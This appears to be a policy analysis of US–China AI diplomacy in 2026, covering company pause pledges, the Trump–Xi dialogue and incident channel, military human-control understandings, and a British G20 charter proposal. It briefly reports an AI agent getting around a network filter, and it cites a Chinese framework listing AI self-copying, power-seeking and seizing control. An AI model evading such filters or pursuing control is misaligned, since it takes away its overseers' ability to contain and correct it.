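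Alarm spread mainly among the people building the systems. More than 1,000 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for an international effort to control the pace of AI development. In his essay, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that, so neither company agreed to slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

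The companies' own pauses were short or partial. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after another agent had got around a network filter. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each company chose what to stop and could decide when to restart. These pauses are some evidence that companies will accept delay after a specific failure, but little evidence that one company's pause makes its rivals stop.

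### The September dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement. China's commerce ministry placed the new dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, alongside tariffs and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This lets negotiators offer tariff cuts or chips in return for restraint, but a trade dispute, over soybeans for example, could also stop the AI talks.

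After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump had coined the American term for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial", so the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither promised any limits.

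This matches the early steps that cautious writers propose. Friedman would begin with hotlines, and MIRI's staged route puts secure communications near the start. RAND's players wished such a channel had existed before their crisis. But in November the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

On 26 September, the day after the American announcement, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Three days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives China little reason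 to believe that American companies will hold back. Kokotajlo's plan to regulate at home first would require American rules that China could see working.

### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI for some time. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese officials can evidently discuss the risk openly, but we can't tell from these statements how much growth or military power their leaders would give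 up because of it. The statements therefore neither confirm nor refute Kokotajlo's guess that those leaders don't yet take the risk very seriously.

China's requests have mostly concerned access. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi promoted open-source AI, offered help to developing countries and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and stop treating so much of it as a security matter (VOV, *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, 2026, in Vietnamese). He was probably thinking of American chip restrictions.

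Chinese companies give many of their models away, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing using open-source AI to seek influence in the rest of the world. A pause would require China to change this policy, because Plan A keeps model weights private and MIRI's draft restricts further training of existing models. Chinese negotiators might give up that influence in return for chips or a share in the best models, but none of these officials has offered to.

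In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies.

### Shenzhen and after

Before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also thinks the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such talks could matter more than the hotline, because governments could develop the test that a conditional treaty needs without first agreeing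 to stop anything. However, tests before release would miss models that companies use only internally.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, as CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports. Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still get because China was trying to build its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China stops depending on American chips, Washington will have less to bargain with, and a future deal would rely more on inspectors in Chinese chip factories.

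At the summit on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". He also told the other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. At a briefing in Washington the next day, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ calls this a new move for Trump and notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also said at the briefing that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That would rule out the American data centres in Mongolia, one of Plan A's main safeguards.

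Bessent reported one concrete result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar reports that neither has said how anyone would monitor it or which actions count as major. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern military uses of AI, and neither limits how fast a country can build superintelligence.

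The US and Chinese governments had scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, with preparations under the trade mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet udn. Whether the round took place is unconfirmed.

Trump's promise of guardrails came during a week of public alarm at home. Microsoft's email had failed, flights had stopped across the country, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had all had serious outages. Officials told Congress that they had found no sign of an attack (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's explanation was that AI was finding security flaws so fast that companies had to repair many systems at once (Los Angeles Times, *‘It’s not fine’*, 2026). Herbert Lin, a Stanford expert interviewed by the newspaper, thought a common cause very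 unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Trump replaced the White House's cyber director over the outages. The outages may also have made him more willing to talk about guardrails, but he has not said so.

An event like this could be a warning shot that nobody recognises. In November 2026, experts and officials could not agree whether the failures had anything in common, unlike the governments in Scher and Thiergart's first story.

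In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The largest new international proposal, however, does not aim to stop AI development. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use his country's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Charter" on AI in 2027. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the charter would commit governments to keeping humans able to intervene, making developers report risks and incidents, and giving independent experts access to models.

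Burnham would need the consent of both the United States and China for a pause, because nearly all frontier development happens there, and does not yet have it. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing, in which middle powers start without waiting for everyone else, according to a Politico report cited in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Those countries could share tests and incident reports, but they could not pause frontier development by themselves.
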